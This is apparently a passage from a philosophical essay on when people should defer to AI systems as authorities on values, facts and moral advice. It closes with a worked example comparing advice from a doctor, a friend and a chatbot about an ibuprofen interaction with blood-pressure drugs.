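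On relational accounts, autonomy depends on having the right relationships. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in 1989 that people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. On this view, the editor helps make the journalist autonomous, much as a partner's support can make people more independent. Marina Oshana goes further and requires that a person actually have power over her own life. The founder's follower fails this test however happy she is, because she would lose everyone she knows if she left. But a nun who thought for years before taking a vow of obedience might fail it too, and many people would say she is living by her own values.

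In the two cases here, how a person came to hold a value and whether she is free to leave are better guides than whether she is content. Regret is a limited guide for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found it among some Claude users, but someone whom a chatbot had thoroughly changed would feel none. The researchers hold that each person must discover her values for herself. Their view need not rule out learning values from others, since a good mentor can help with that discovery, but it does rule out having an adviser choose them.

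### AI as an authority on facts

Zagzebski thinks an authority doesn't need a mind, and counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, therefore thinks some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to know about a subject. Other philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. A thermometer is useful whether or not we call it an authority, so this disagreement affects what we should call an AI system more than whether we should rely on it.

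Lange argues that an AI system's output should not replace the user's own reasons. If a system is usually right, people may assume that it has taken into account everything they know. The system also shows none of the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubts. If a doctor sets aside her own reasoning and accepts an unexplained diagnosis, she is left without her own reasons or the system's.

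He proposes that people defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system probably hasn't considered.

These conditions make sense, but they suit a radiologist better than a patient, who won't know what researchers have validated or which errors keep recurring. The last condition is the most useful to her because she may be able to apply it without any knowledge of kidneys. For example, she knows that she stopped taking one of her tablets in March and hasn't told the chatbot. She might still overrate how much such facts matter, and Hardwig would tell her to let an expert judge.

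Lange also expects his approach to preserve experts' skills, because they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This is uncertain, because the Polish doctors still had to decide which of the software's marks to act on, yet they found fewer adenomas when they worked without it.

He concludes that few current AI systems meet the requirements, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. A general chatbot is harder to assess, because its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

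### AI as a moral adviser

In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would work out what users' principles imply. Users would choose the principles themselves, so the system would avoid some of the objections to moral deference. But it would also help users with bad principles apply them more consistently.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that good answers to moral questions don't show that a language model has moral understanding or concern. It adds that models can answer from several incompatible moral positions instead of holding one. A source can still be reliable without understanding. Lackey gives the example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing in it. But we can check the teacher's lessons against a biology textbook, and there is no agreed textbook for checking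 a model's moral answers.

We can detect some failures in moral advice without a theory of ethics. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research in which different models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas, and other research in which models tended to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If a chatbot tells a husband that he was right to read his wife's messages and tells her that he was wrong, at least one answer is mistaken. The paper also argues that models' advice lacks the backing of any particular community. A priest or rabbi speaks for a tradition that followers can study and argue with, which makes the advice easier to question but not necessarily right.

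Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, want AI to support a user's moral growth without taking over her judgement. They tested language models with different personas in conversations about six moral scenarios. They think an assistant should offer another point of view at critical moments instead of always going along with the user. This would address Hills's worry better than giving a verdict would. The assistant could still steer people by choosing which questions to ask, and a user who needs an answer quickly may find this approach frustrating.

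### The same advice from a doctor, a friend and an AI system

Suppose a woman of 60 takes ramipril and a diuretic for high blood pressure, and ibuprofen for a sore knee. Someone tells her to replace the ibuprofen with paracetamol, because ibuprofen combined with her other two drugs can damage her kidneys. This is good advice, but she doesn't know that. How much she should trust it depends partly on who gives it.

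| | Doctor | Friend | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Has passed medical exams, but patients rarely see her error rate | Probably none on medicines | May have good test results, perhaps for an earlier version |
| Accountability | Answers to a regulator | Risks the friendship | The company may be liable, but proving it could be hard |
| Interests | Usually wants her well, but may earn more from extra visits | Usually wants her well | Depends on who built it and who pays for it |
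| Means of checking | Can explain, examine her and order a kidney test | Can say where she heard it | Can explain at length and name the interaction, which she can then look up |

The doctor is the best source if the woman can reach her. The doctor has the woman's medical records, whereas a chatbot may know only what the woman types. If she forgets to mention the diuretic, the chatbot could give a sensible answer about the wrong combination of medicines.

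Raz's test compares a source with the alternatives a person has. At eleven at night, the woman's only alternative to the chatbot may be her own guess. If the chatbot is reliable on common medicines, following it until morning could be reasonable, even though the doctor would be better. The friend may be more useful than her lack of training suggests if she is repeating what a pharmacist told her. But if she got her advice from the same chatbot, her agreement adds almost no evidence that the advice is right.

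The woman can also check this advice easily. The leaflet in the ibuprofen box has a warning about blood pressure medicines, and a pharmacist can confirm the interaction in a minute. Either check protects her better than asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

How much harm a mistake could do also matters. If she stops the ibuprofen unnecessarily, her knee may hurt more for a night. If a source told her to stop the ramipril instead and she did, her blood pressure could rise without her noticing, so she should want to speak to her doctor or pharmacist first, even if the chatbot had been right about the ibuprofen.
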